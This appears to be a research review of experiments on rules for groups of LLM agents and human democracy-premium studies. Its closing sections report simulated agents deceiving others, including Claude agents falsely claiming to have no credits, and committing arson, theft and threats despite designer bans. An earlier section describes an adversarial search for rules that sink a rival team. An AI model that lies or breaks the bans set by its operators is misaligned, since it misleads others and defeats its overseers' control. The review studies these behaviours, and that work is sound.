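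### Punishment hidden in the scores

Groups without rules scored 0.332 at a multiplier of 1.5, less than the 0.350 they would have earned by never contributing. Free-riding can't explain this shortfall, so something else was destroying their wealth. The runs at a multiplier of 1.0 show the probable cause.

At 1.0, contributions can't change a group's total wealth, so every group should finish with 75% of the benchmark. The groups without rules averaged only 65.4%. Punishment is the only other way to lose wealth in this game, and each token spent on it reduces the group's total by four, including the three that the target loses. The shortfall is 9.6% of 2,400 tokens, or about 231 tokens, which implies that each group spent about 58 tokens on punishment, or 2.4% of the 2,400-token budget.

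The stability score gives the same figure for conflict, 2.4%. Productivity and survival alone would give these groups a score of 0.4268, but their average score was 0.4220. Conflict has a weight of 0.2, so it must have been 0.024 to account for the difference of 0.0048.

The appendix nevertheless states that conflict was zero in every public goods run. The paper gives two definitions of conflict for this game. The main text defines it as free-riding within a team, while the appendix and the prompt used in the search define it as the share of the token budget spent on punishment. The published scores fit only the second definition, because groups that contributed so little would have scored far lower if free-riding had counted.

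The same method gives estimates for every condition. If players contribute a share f of the tokens they receive, and spend a share C of the budget on punishment, then

productivity = [0.75 × (1 + (m − 1) × f) − 4C] / m.

The paper's tables give productivity and the score gives C, so f is the only unknown. When the multiplier is 1.0, the term containing f disappears, so contributions can't be estimated.

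| Multiplier | Rules | Tokens contributed | Budget spent on punishment | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 14% | 2.3% | 284 |
| 1.5 | Voted | 34% | 0.8% | 338 |
| 1.5 | Optimised | 97% | 0.1% | 444 |
| 1.0 | None | – | 2.4% | 261 |
| 1.0 | Voted | – | 0.5% | 292 |
| 1.0 | Optimised | – | about 0 | 300 |
| 0.75 | None | 1% | 3.0% | 251 |
| 0.75 | Voted | 35% | 0.7% | 263 |
| 0.75 | Optimised | 98% | about 0 | 226 |

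Niranjani and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from rounded averages. The logs of what each agent did would be better evidence, but the differences are too large for rounding to explain.

The voting groups contributed about a third of their tokens whether contributing helped the group or harmed it. This is evidence against the claim that their rules tracked the incentives. The agents who adjusted were those with no rules, whose contributions fell from 14% to 1%. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found a similar sensitivity to incentives in three other models, which cooperated more at higher multipliers without any voting.

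On these estimates, the voting groups beat the groups without rules at 0.75 because punishing less saved them more tokens than they lost by contributing. At 1.0, their whole lead came from punishing less, since nothing else could affect the result. Of the voted rules' leads over no rules, only the one at 1.0 remains significant after correction for the paper's 18 comparisons. At 1.5, two separate batches of runs each gave p = .004, which is fairly convincing taken together. A little over half of the lead at 1.5 came from higher contributions.

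It is less clear why agents without rules punished so much. At 0.75 almost nobody was contributing, so they were very unlikely to be defending a norm of cooperation. More likely, they were trying to avoid elimination, since the Overseer eliminates the poorest player and an agent near the bottom could escape by making a rival poorer. If so, much of the benefit of having rules in this experiment came from reducing punishment that the Overseer had encouraged. A public goods game without eliminations might show a smaller benefit, or none.

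### No group adopted costly punishment

Niranjani and colleagues put most emphasis on the finding that none of 30 voting groups proposed a rule telling agents to punish each other at their own expense, though the search did find such a rule. They infer that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, and that this explains much of the difference in scores.

The evidence for the finding is limited. The published breakdown covers only the rules that groups adopted, which a program sorted by keyword, so it omits proposals that were voted down. That omission matters because the agents in Rehm's fishery proposed hundreds of laws that removed members and then rejected nearly all of them. Also, only ten of the 30 groups played the public goods game. In the other games, traders had no way to punish anyone, and gridworld agents could only attack or steal. Even if each group had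 a one-in-four chance of adopting punishment, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did. The breakdown also leaves out another 30 voting groups from the multiplier test.

The voters were willing to penalise members as long as nobody in the group had to pay to impose the penalties. The final rules of 29 of the 30 groups include administrative penalties, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little, though nothing in the game could enforce them.

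People have a similar preference. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* compares punishment by individual players with punishment paid for from a common fund. A fund is a sensible solution to the second-order free-rider problem, and the voting agents may have been looking for the same solution in a game that didn't offer it.

Human groups also take time to accept punishment. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), 40 groups of four students played a public goods game and voted three or five times on who could be punished. At the first vote, the most common choice was to ban all punishment. By the last vote, nearly all groups allowed it, but only against people who contributed less than average (or, in a few cases, average or less). Across 160 group votes, no group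 allowed punishment of those who contributed more than average.

When Ertan and colleagues let people punish anyone, 28% of punishments fell on above-average contributors. Contributions rose, but the groups wasted so much on punishing that they earned no more than when punishment was banned. Groups that allowed punishment only of low contributors had higher contributions and higher earnings.

The students had help that the agents lacked. Punishment was already on their ballot, so they didn't have to invent it. Before each later vote, they also saw the rules that all four groups in their session had chosen and the contributions and earnings that followed, a small version of the feedback a search receives. A voting agent saw only its own group's history. The prompt that asked it for proposals summarised performance but didn't list the actions available in the game, although the agent may have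 remembered them from earlier turns.

Punishment probably would not have helped either. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in a public goods game where players received 20 tokens per round. Adding costly punishment to this game raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the Qwen agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment. Teo treats that pattern as tentative because it changed with model size and wording, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a group of these Qwen agents would have been right to leave punishment out of its rules.

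Agents rarely used punishment under the optimised rules. They contributed 97% of their tokens at 1.5, so there were few offenders. The threat of punishment may have kept them contributing, as it does in the human experiments, or they may have contributed 10 tokens simply because the first rule required it. The second explanation is more plausible because they still contributed almost everything at 0.75, when contributing made them all poorer.

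The threatened punishment is also rather weak. Five contributors are enough to deter a lone free-rider, but if two players free-ride and the four contributors split their punishment evenly between the two, each free-rider loses only 6 tokens, less than the 7.5 it gained. Running the game with the contribution rule alone would show whether the punishment rule has any effect. Without that test, we can't attribute the gap in scores to the absence of punishment from the voted rules. Nearly 90% of the gap at 1.5 comes from higher contributions, and an instruction to contribute everything may have been enough to produce them.

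### What differed besides the author

The voting and optimised groups differed in much more than who had written their rules.

- The model drafting rules for the search had the exact score formula in its prompt. The prompt also explained that free-riding is each player's best response and that the group does best if everyone contributes, and it described how to punish. A further prompt for judging candidates asked whether they resisted free-riding and used punishment strategically. Voters had to consider "stability and cooperation" without seeing the formula.
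- The search had 30 rounds in which to draft rules and test them in complete games. A voting group in the public goods game had four votes within a single game and couldn't see how any other rules would have turned out.
- The experimenters switched off the debate phase, so agents voted on proposals without discussing them. The paper's title contrasts "deliberation" with evolution, but no deliberation in the ordinary sense took place.
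- The published optimised rules were the ones that had scored best on the same ten random seeds used for the comparison. This favours them, though it can't matter much in the public goods game, where obeying any rule to contribute everything gives 0.475.
- Optimised rules applied from the start. Voting groups played the first ten rounds without any.

The late start alone could account for nearly half of the difference. A third of all turns (60 of 180) fall in the first ten rounds, when the whole group is still playing. A voting group that behaved like a group without rules for those rounds, then adopted full contribution at its first vote and obeyed perfectly, would score about 0.43. That is about 0.04 below the groups with optimised rules, which scored 0.470. The actual voting groups scored 0.380, which is 0.09 below.

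Whether a group's rules were self-made or optimised, they appeared in the same place in each agent's prompt, under the same heading, and the prompt didn't say who had written them. An agent that had voted for a rule couldn't tell it from an imposed one unless the votes were still among the last 25 messages in its memory. The experiment therefore compares the content of two sets of rules, along with the information and time available for writing them, and its scores are not evidence for or against the legitimacy of either method.

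Niranjani and colleagues recommend search for stable, well-understood settings where private and common interests clearly conflict, and voting where incentives may shift. Their results fit the advice about search but support the advice about voting less well. That advice is based on the runs at 0.75, where the voting groups still contributed a third of their tokens to a pool that lost money.

### Opponents and other models

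Agents may face conditions their rules weren't made for because the payoffs change, or because they meet others who don't share those rules. In the arms-race experiments, Kumar and colleagues gave one team the best constitution from the earlier gridworld search, then spent 30 rounds searching for a constitution that would let a rival team outscore it. The rival never took the lead. It trailed by 0.27 on average and by 0.079 at its closest.

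The result was much worse when the rival's only aim was to do harm. A search for rules that would minimise the cooperative team's score, testing each candidate five times, kept that score between 0.13 and 0.40 for all 30 rounds. A 20-line program that walked to the nearest opponent and attacked did better, eliminating the entire cooperative team by turn 8. The optimised constitution allows agents to fight only in self-defence, which was efficient among cooperative agents but left them easy targets for this attacker. No comparable test exists for voted rules, so it isn't known whether agents who could amend their rules would have responded in time.

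Rules may also stop working when the model changes. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, gave the same tasks to teams of agents organised like seven historical governments, varying who plans, reviews and carries out the work. A structure based on Tang dynasty China, in which a reviewer can send plans back for revision, did best with the model MiniMax M2.5, completing 88.2% of tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it was the worst of the seven, at 27.2%. A structure based on Edo Japan, with units working in parallel, completed 87.7% with Gemini and 12.3% with Kimi K2.5.

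These are ways of dividing up work, not rules for managing conflicts of interest, but the same caution applies to a constitution tested on one model. Niranjani and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B both to write the optimised rules and to play under them. An operator who upgrades the model would be wise to test the rules again, even if the task hasn't changed.

### Optimised rules that agents can amend

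Niranjani and colleagues propose combining the two methods. A search would supply the first set of rules, and the agents could then amend them by vote as conditions changed. They hope the result would keep what the search discovered about enforcement and the voters' ability to respond to change. The recalculation weakens both parts of the argument, since agents hardly used the punishment rule and the voting groups' contributions didn't respond to the multiplier.

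There is still a simpler case for the proposal. Agents without rules cut their contributions to 1% when the multiplier fell to 0.75, so they evidently understood that contributing was no longer worthwhile. Being able to repeal one bad instruction might be enough to let them act on that understanding. It would also avoid the handicap of playing ten rounds with no rules.

The danger is that agents will weaken rules that still work. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models farming agents that each follow a short list of principles and revise it between rounds. Even if the list starts out altruistic, competition can gradually remove the altruism, much as a company can pursue only growth while its charter still uses public-spirited language. The voting group that cut its minimum contribution to 1% did so when the multiplier was 1.5, a level at which contributing still benefited everyone.

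Self-interest doesn't always favour such a change. In the ordinary game at 1.5, every player earns more when all contribute than when nobody does, so even a selfish player should vote to keep a rule that binds everyone. Such a player is tempted to break the rule rather than repeal it. When the poorest player is eliminated, relative wealth matters too, which complicates this. Agents may also misjudge what a lower minimum will do.

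One safeguard is to make some rules harder to amend than others. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes this for the agents that run buildings, where ordinary rules would cover tariffs and comfortable temperatures. In the public goods game, it isn't obvious which rules to protect. If agents can't easily amend the instruction to contribute 10 tokens, the group may be stuck with it at 0.75. It would be safer to protect the voting procedure and the aim of making the group better off, and leave the amount open.

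Another safeguard is to test amendments before they become permanent. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, built the system closest so far to the combined method. Their teams of agents search the web, study code and answer questions about documents, and they can propose changes to their own roles, prompts and constitution. In one arrangement, every member may propose changes, and other members review them and support or oppose them. The old and new versions of the team then attempt the same 20 problems, and the system reverses the changes if the new version does clearly worse.

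The test is deliberately lenient. If the old team solves 10 of the 20 problems, the system reverses the changes only when the new team solves 8 or fewer. Suppose each problem is an independent trial. The system would then reverse changes that made no difference to a 50% success rate about a quarter of the time, by chance, and keep changes that cut it to 40% about 40% of the time. Using more problems would reduce both errors but cost more. Hwang and colleagues found that repeating the same team's attempt changed the outcome on about a third of the problems.

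Letting teams revise themselves rarely helped on its own. With a suitable mix of models and way of making decisions, the best teams outperformed a strong agent working and learning alone by up to 25 points. They did this by giving authority to their most capable member, while the others mostly stepped back. That makes sense when everyone wants the right answer to the same question. But when members serve rival principals, giving the most capable agent control could be what the other principals wanted rules to prevent.

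The combination that Niranjani and colleagues propose remains untested, because Hwang and colleagues didn't start their teams with a constitution found by search, and their tasks contain no temptation to free-ride. A direct test would give several groups the optimised public goods rules and lower the multiplier halfway through the game. Some groups would keep the rules fixed, some could amend them by vote, and some would receive rules from a new search. The test would also need groups that could amend the rules while the multiplier stayed at 1.5, to show whether they leave a good rule alone.

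## Whether people obey rules more when they have voted for them

Niranjani and colleagues' experiment left open whether agents obey a rule more because they made it. Economists have studied that question in people for decades, usually by paying students to play a game of cooperation in which some groups vote on a rule and others have the same rule imposed on them. The extra compliance that voting causes, with the rule and the kinds of voters held fixed, is called the democracy premium. One carefully controlled experiment found a large premium, but later work has often found a smaller one or none.

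### Why a plain comparison misleads

In studies outside the laboratory, Pranab Bardhan found that Indian farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had written the rules themselves, and Bruno Frey found less tax evasion in Swiss cantons where citizens took more part in government. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) cite both findings in *Institutions and Behavior* and explain why they can't show whether taking part makes people more likely to obey. Farmers who manage to write their own rules may already trust each other more than those who don't, and might have kept an official's rules just as well.

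Forming groups at random doesn't remove this problem. Suppose that people who favour a fine cooperate 80% of the time under it, that everyone else cooperates 40% of the time, and that nobody cares who imposed it. If half of all people favour the fine, groups that have it imposed on them will cooperate 60% of the time on average. A group of four that adopts it by three votes to one will cooperate 70% of the time. Voting hasn't changed anyone's behaviour. The difference of 10 percentage points is a selection effect, because the voting group contains more people who wanted the fine.

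*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) simulated thousands of experiments, each with a hundred groups of five, in which voting had no effect on anyone. A plain comparison of voted and imposed rules still produced a statistically significant difference about 85% of the time.

### A vote that the computer may ignore

To get round this problem, Dal Bó and colleagues had everybody vote and then ignored some of the votes. They recruited 276 students at Brown University and divided them into groups of four. In each round, a computer paired the members of each group to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators received 50 points each, and two defectors received 40 each. When only one player defected, the defector received 60 and the cooperator 10. Over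 ten rounds, cooperation fell from 32% to 7%.

The students then voted on a fine of 12 points for lone defectors, which would reduce their 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating pays slightly more against a cooperator (50 points rather than 48), but defecting still pays much more against a defector (40 rather than 10). If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating pays more on average only when

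50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 30/32, or about 94%. The fine therefore makes it possible for selfish players to cooperate, but it doesn't make it safe. That may be why only 53% of the students voted for it. In Dal Bó, *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, there is a useful contrast: when students in a similar game could vote to remove the option of defecting altogether, every group did so.

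After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, with the computer breaking ties. If it didn't, it chose at random whether to impose the fine or leave the game unchanged. Students saw on screen whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided this, but not how many people had voted each way.

This override design lets researchers compare people who voted the same way and played the same game, but differed in whether their group or the computer chose it. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round after the vote, with the number of students in brackets.

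| Student's own vote | Fine, chosen by vote | Fine, imposed by computer | No fine, chosen by vote | No fine, imposed by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% (55) | 58% (33) | 24% (25) | 24% (34) |
| Against the fine | 41% (17) | 42% (31) | 15% (55) | 4% (26) |
| All | 72% (72) | 50% (64) | 18% (80) | 15% (60) |

Cooperation was 22 points higher in groups that had voted for the fine than in groups that had it imposed on them. Some of that gap is due to selection, because 76% of the students under a voted fine had supported it, compared with 52% under an imposed one. But the gap was still 24 points among supporters alone (p = .009), and there was no gap among opponents.

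Under the voted fine, 72% of players cooperated, even though at that rate a student could expect about 39 points from cooperating and 46 from defecting. Their cooperation therefore counts as compliance in the strict sense.

### Working out the premium

Groups that adopted the fine by vote cooperated 72.2% of the time, while groups that rejected it cooperated 17.5% of the time, a difference of about 55 points. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 4 of those points to selection, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the democracy premium.

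They find the selection effect by asking how much the groups without a fine would have cooperated if they had contained the same mix of voters as the groups that adopted it. Of the 72 students under a voted fine, 17 had opposed it and 55 had supported it. With that mix, cooperation without a fine would have been

(17/72) × 14.55 + (55/72) × 24.00 = 21.8%,

which is 4.3 points above the actual 17.5%.

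The effect of the fine itself comes from the groups whose votes the computer ignored. Keeping the same mix of voters, imposing the fine raised cooperation by

(17/72) × (41.94 − 3.85) + (55/72) × (57.58 − 23.53) = 35.0 points.

The premium is the remainder, 54.7 − 4.3 − 35.0, or about 15 points. The published figures of 36 and 14 appear to contain a small arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The fine was roughly 40% more effective when people chose it by vote than when it was imposed.

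The premium averaged 15 points but varied a great deal. Among supporters, it stayed between 20 and 32 points for the rest of the game. Among opponents, it was zero at first, rose to about 30 points in the middle rounds and then faded. Part of that rise occurred because opponents in groups that had chosen the fine were more likely to meet cooperative partners.

The effect of voting on cooperation also varied with mathematical ability. Among supporters of the fine with lower scores on a college entrance test in mathematics, 86% cooperated when the fine was voted in and 38% when it was imposed. Among those with higher scores, the figures were 77% and 76%. Each comparison involves only a few dozen people, so the difference could be partly luck, but it suggests that voting may not have this effect on everyone, even among students at one university.

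A second way to remove selection effects is to look only at groups whose votes split two against two, since chance alone decided what happened to them. Cooperation over the last ten rounds was 52% where the votes counted and 44% where the computer imposed the fine. The difference is in the same direction, but it comes from comparing six groups with five and isn't reliable on its own.

### Arithmetic for money, and a fine too small to deter

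The override design requires votes that won't count, and these rarely exist outside a laboratory. Dal Bó and colleagues later devised a method that doesn't need them. It averages the behaviour of supporters and opponents under a voted rule, weighting them by their shares of the whole population rather than their shares of the groups that adopted the rule. This removes the selection effect if people's votes are independent of those of others in their group. Applied to the Brown data, including some later sessions, the method gave a premium of 13 points (p = .04).

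They also ran a new experiment with 216 students at the University of York, who spent 20 minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers and could browse the internet instead. The choice was between a flat payment of £8 and 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on this, and the computer chose for the others. Under payment per answer, voters who had wanted it got 51.25 sums right on average, and those who hadn't got 36.2. Since 56% of all voters wanted it, the properly weighted average is

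0.56 × 51.25 + 0.44 × 36.2 = about 44.6.

Groups that had no vote averaged 41.0 answers. The difference of 3.5 could easily be due to chance (p = .21), though the data don't rule out a gain of as many as nine. A plain comparison would have shown a significant gain of 6.8 answers (p = .03), but mostly because people who are good at sums prefer to be paid for each one.

Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that the premium may arise only when people's best choice depends on what others do. A student adding numbers for her own pay has no reason to care whether the rest of her group will do the same. The experiments also differed in how they imposed rules. In the Brown experiment, everyone under an imposed rule had voted and then learned that the computer had ignored their vote, while at York the groups without a vote were never asked for one. Some of the Brown premium might therefore come from lost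 goodwill among people whose votes were ignored, rather than from added goodwill among people whose votes counted.

A rule that people have a clear incentive to break should be a better test of obedience. Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, used such a rule with 402 students in Mannheim. Each member of a group of three received 20 tokens, and each token contributed to the pool returned half a token to every member. The rule required everyone to contribute all 20 tokens and fined anyone who didn't 4 tokens. A player who kept all 20 still ended up 6 tokens better off than by contributing them, because keeping them gained 10 tokens before the fine.

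The computer could ignore the votes, as at Brown, and either reveal or conceal how the majority had voted. This let Gallier separate the effect of what people learn from a vote from the effect of having decided by vote. In the first round afterwards, members of groups that voted the rule in contributed an average of 16.1 tokens, compared with 7.9 in groups that voted it down. Of the 8.2-token difference, the rule itself accounted for 7.1, selection for 0.2 and information for −0.1. The remaining 1.0 was the democracy premium, which was not statistically significant (p = .77).

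This is weak evidence against a premium, because the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −6 and 8 tokens. Supporters of the rule also contributed 16.9 tokens when the computer imposed it and told them that most of their group agreed, so a vote had little room to raise contributions.

More surprisingly, people who had voted against the rule contributed 14.7 tokens when their group adopted it, but only 2.0 when the computer imposed it and told them that the majority had wanted it. Gallier concludes that people are more willing to comply with a rule they dislike if the majority really decided on it. However, the figure of 2.0 comes from only four people. Another 13 opponents, who had the rule imposed without hearing how the vote had gone, contributed 9.8 tokens. The effect may be real, but the experiment doesn't reliably measure its size, and opponents at Brown initially showed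 no such effect.

### A divided record

In *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, Markussen and Tyran (2023) list about two dozen papers that report more cooperation under democratically chosen rules or leaders, and about sixteen that report mixed, negligible or negative effects. They conclude that the benefit "cannot be considered a stylized fact", meaning a pattern regular enough for economists to take for granted.

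Even that count overstates the evidence for a democracy premium. Markussen and Tyran's "dividend of democracy" includes selection, so a paper can count as positive because cooperative groups chose a cooperative rule. Only a handful of experiments have used an override to separate the effect of voting from selection. The count also ignores the size of each study and any disappointing results that were never published.

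Some of the disappointing results come from people who were put at a disadvantage by a vote. Matthias Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann studied groups whose members had different minimum contributions. Members with relatively high minimums contributed less when the group had voted for the minimums than when the experimenters had imposed them. People may find a high minimum easier to accept from experimenters than from group members who voted themselves a lower one.

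Culture may also matter. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld had found in Switzerland that a mild fine worked much better when people voted for it. But when Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, tested students and workers in China, participants cooperated most when the rule was imposed from above. Vollan and colleagues attribute this result to the participants who placed more value on accepting authority. Researchers can't assign values to people at random, so the real cause might be some other trait that goes with respect for authority. Markussen and Tyran report benefits from democratic procedures in Uganda, Indonesia and Egypt, but none in a field study in Liberia, so the results don't divide neatly between Western democracies and the rest of the world.

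### Choosing a leader instead of a rule

Most people in democracies vote for representatives rather than laws. An experiment with 280 participants in Hamburg used almost the same game and fine as the Brown experiment, but had one member of each group decide whether to adopt the fine. Some groups elected this leader, and others had one chosen by lottery. The computer could then override the leader's decision, and everyone learned what the leader had wanted, whether or not it took effect.

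By the same decomposition as before, the premium was 47 points with elected leaders and a statistically insignificant 19 with leaders chosen by lot. When the fine was in force, cooperation was only about 17 points higher if an elected leader had chosen it than if the computer had. Most of the rest of the 47-point premium came from groups without the fine, where about a quarter of members cooperated if the elected leader had rejected it and more than twice that share did if the computer had withheld it. An elected leader's refusal seems to have discouraged people at least as much as approval encouraged them, though only six groups had an elected leader who refused the fine and whose decision stood.

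Nearly half the voters said they had chosen someone who seemed cooperative, but the winners had cooperated less than the others in the earlier rounds, so the elections didn't work by selecting more cooperative people. The response was strongest among people who hadn't wanted the fine, whereas at Brown it came from those who had.

Elected officials may also behave differently from unelected ones. *Inherited Institutions* (Langenbach and Tausch, 2017) describes an experiment, co-run by Tausch, in which a third party could punish players who contributed too little. Contributions were higher at first when players had elected this person. But elected punishers were more lenient, and contributions eventually became higher under the stricter, unelected ones.

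### Rules inherited from earlier voters

Most rules outlast the people who voted for them. Langenbach and Tausch tested whether the benefits of a vote last when a group's members change. In their experiment, 300 people in Bonn each played Gallier's 20-token game once, with the same 4-token fine. Half of them formed a first generation, whose groups either voted on the rule or had a random draw decide. Each group in the second generation inherited the outcome of the vote or draw from one group in the first. Its members learned how the decision had been made, but not how much their predecessors had contributed.

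| Average contribution out of 20 | Rule adopted by vote | Rule imposed at random | Rule rejected by vote | Rule withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 14.3 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Second generation | 10.9 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

In the first generation, people contributed about 4 tokens more under a rule they had voted for than under an imposed one (p = .028). Selection accounts for part of that gap, because supporters were far more likely than opponents to end up under a voted rule and also contributed more there. In the second generation, where selection can't contribute to the gap, it was half a token (p = .846).

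Langenbach and Tausch infer that people have to take part in the vote themselves, and that institutions therefore need to be renewed regularly by vote. The experiment is too small to confirm this, because its results are compatible with an inherited benefit of up to about 4 tokens, as large as the benefit in the first generation. The second generation also couldn't see that the voted rule had worked well for its predecessors, which new members of a real organisation usually can.

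The effect of a rejection, by contrast, did seem to carry over. People whose predecessors had voted the rule down contributed 4.7 tokens, compared with 7.9 where a random draw had withheld it (p = .045). They also expected less from others. A vote against fining free-riders gives people a discouraging view of others, even when the voters were strangers who have since left. Proposing a rule and losing the vote may therefore leave a group worse off than never proposing it.

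### Voting on how to share the proceeds

More recent work shows how easily the effect of a rule's content can be confused with the effect of how people chose it. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 76 online groups of five played a public goods game for 25 rounds. Each member received 10 units per round, and contributions to the pool were doubled. In some groups, members voted every round on whether to divide the pool equally among everyone, only among those who had contributed at least the average, or only among those who had contributed no more than the average. The other groups had no vote and always divided it equally among everyone.

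Average contributions were 3.9 units without a vote and 7.0 with a free vote. But the voters mostly chose to reward contributors, which made contributing more profitable. If four members each contribute 10 units and the pool is divided equally, the fifth ends with 20 units by contributing 10 and 26 by contributing nothing. If the pool is instead divided equally among those who gave at least the average, the fifth still ends with 20 by contributing 10, but with only 10 by contributing nothing. Even people who didn't care where a rule came from would have contributed more under this one. Salahshour and colleagues therefore don't claim that voting by itself raised cooperation. To measure the effect of voting itself, they would have needed groups on which the computer imposed the same divisions that the voters chose.

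The experiment is more informative about the cost of taking part. Members abstained 2% of the time when voting was free, 27% when it cost 1 unit and 40% when it cost 3. Average contributions fell to 6.4 units at the lower price and 5.1 at the higher, but stayed above those of the groups without a vote. Voting had itself become a public good. At the higher price, abstainers earned about 2 units more per round than voters in the same group because they shared in the results without paying to vote. Afterwards, people in these groups remembered voting to reward contributors more often than they had.

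### Signals, commitment and fairness

If voting does make people more cooperative, it may be because a vote tells them what others are likely to do. At Brown, cooperating under the fine was profitable only if the partner was very likely to cooperate too, so a sign of the partner's good intentions could be useful. Markussen and Tyran cite a study by Thomas Jensen and Markussen that fits this explanation. In a prisoner's dilemma, voting raised cooperation much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, where the result reveals less about any one partner. The lack of a voting effect at York also fits, since nobody there needed to predict what others would do. Copies of a single AI model might learn little from a vote if they already expect one another to act alike.

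Dal Bó and colleagues tested this explanation with another 148 students. This time, the computer told each group whether at least two or at most two of its members had voted for the fine, even when it then ignored their votes. Supporters who knew that at least two had favoured the fine could infer as much about their group as supporters in a group that had adopted it. Yet only 62.5% of them cooperated under an imposed fine, compared with 82% under a voted one in the original sessions. Knowing how others had voted thus accounted for about 5 points of the 24-point premium. Supporters who heard that at most two had favoured the fine cooperated just as much (64%), so the news itself seems to have made little difference.

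This doesn't fully rule out expectations as an explanation. A joint decision can give everyone an obvious cue to start cooperating at the same moment, even if it reveals nothing new about what each person wanted. People then have more reason to cooperate because they expect others to do so. The comparison also relies on sessions held about three years apart, though the students in both were similar and voted in much the same way.

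A second explanation is commitment. Someone who has voted for a fine on defectors may feel hypocritical about defecting. But the supporters whose votes the computer ignored had cast the same vote, and they cooperated 24 points less. Commitment can therefore explain the difference only if it comes from a vote that took effect. It also doesn't obviously explain why people who voted against a rule would obey it.

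If people obey rules because they think the procedure was fair, as Tyler's work suggests, voting on a rule should increase compliance among the losers as well as the winners. Results for the losers are mixed. At Brown, opponents of the fine initially cooperated no more when their group had chosen it. In Mannheim and Hamburg, the vote had a stronger effect on opponents than on supporters, though the Mannheim result depends on four people. In Bonn, knowing that earlier members had held a fair vote didn't measurably help.

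The effects of fairness and resentment are also hard to separate in an override experiment, because everyone under an imposed rule has just seen a computer discard their vote. A comparison group that was never given a vote would help. If that group cooperated as much as the people who chose the rule, the apparent benefit of voting would actually come from reduced cooperation among people whose votes were discarded.

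## Whether AI agents obey their rules, and what makes them

Experiments on people now test whether voting on a rule makes them more likely to obey it. Experiments on AI agents are less advanced, and most compare what backs a rule (nothing, a written text, penalties, or software that blocks the forbidden act) without considering who made it. Their results are still relevant to the value of a vote, because voting can't improve compliance with a rule that agents already follow perfectly or that software makes impossible to break.

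### Five towns without enforcement

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had jobs, lasting memories and more than 120 tools, some of which let them punch each other, steal or set fire to buildings. They constantly lost energy and died if they didn't spend credits to restore it.

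Each town began with a constitution of five articles, which its agents could amend by a 70% vote. The designers put the bans on violence, theft and arson in the prompt and the tool descriptions. Nothing enforced these bans. An agent could file a complaint at the police station, but this had no effect, as Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) note in *Guardrails Between Agents*, which reports a follow-up experiment.

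| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few | 0 |
| All four mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 |

The crime total for the Grok town comes from Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, and the total for the Gemini town comes from Moneywise. The Grok town's 180 crimes probably didn't cause its extinction within four days, although Angelo's headline mentions the two together. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from the logs that the Grok town's agents ran out of energy. Both towns averaged about 45 crimes a day, but the Gemini town lost no agents.

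The table gives one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general pattern held, though the numbers varied. They chose cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

Some rules were hard to follow consistently. The prompt listed punching and intimidation as ways for an agent to raise its Influence, a need it had to keep up, but also said that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent playing an angry character could take as permission. Article 2 of the constitution made silence a breach of civic duty, while Article 3 permitted it. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never voted, which breached Article 2 but complied with Article 3.

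The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they told more verified lies than the agents in any other town. In 18 messages, agents begged for credits and claimed to have none when, according to the records, they had some. This count overstates the number of separate lies, because a plea sent to five neighbours counts as five. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but the articles and prompt passages they print don't forbid it. The agents may therefore have lied without clearly breaking any rule they had read.

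The Claude town also had the most active legislature. Its agents voted 332 times on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, although the designers had told them not to vote for everything. They passed a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Akkil and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents obeyed these laws. Their crime figures cover only the designers' bans, so the towns provide no evidence that agents follow their own rules more faithfully than rules set by others.

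### How neighbours affect an agent's behaviour

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Of the two Claude agents, only Kade committed any crimes, and it committed three. Kade's role was to take risks and publish the results, and it had committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

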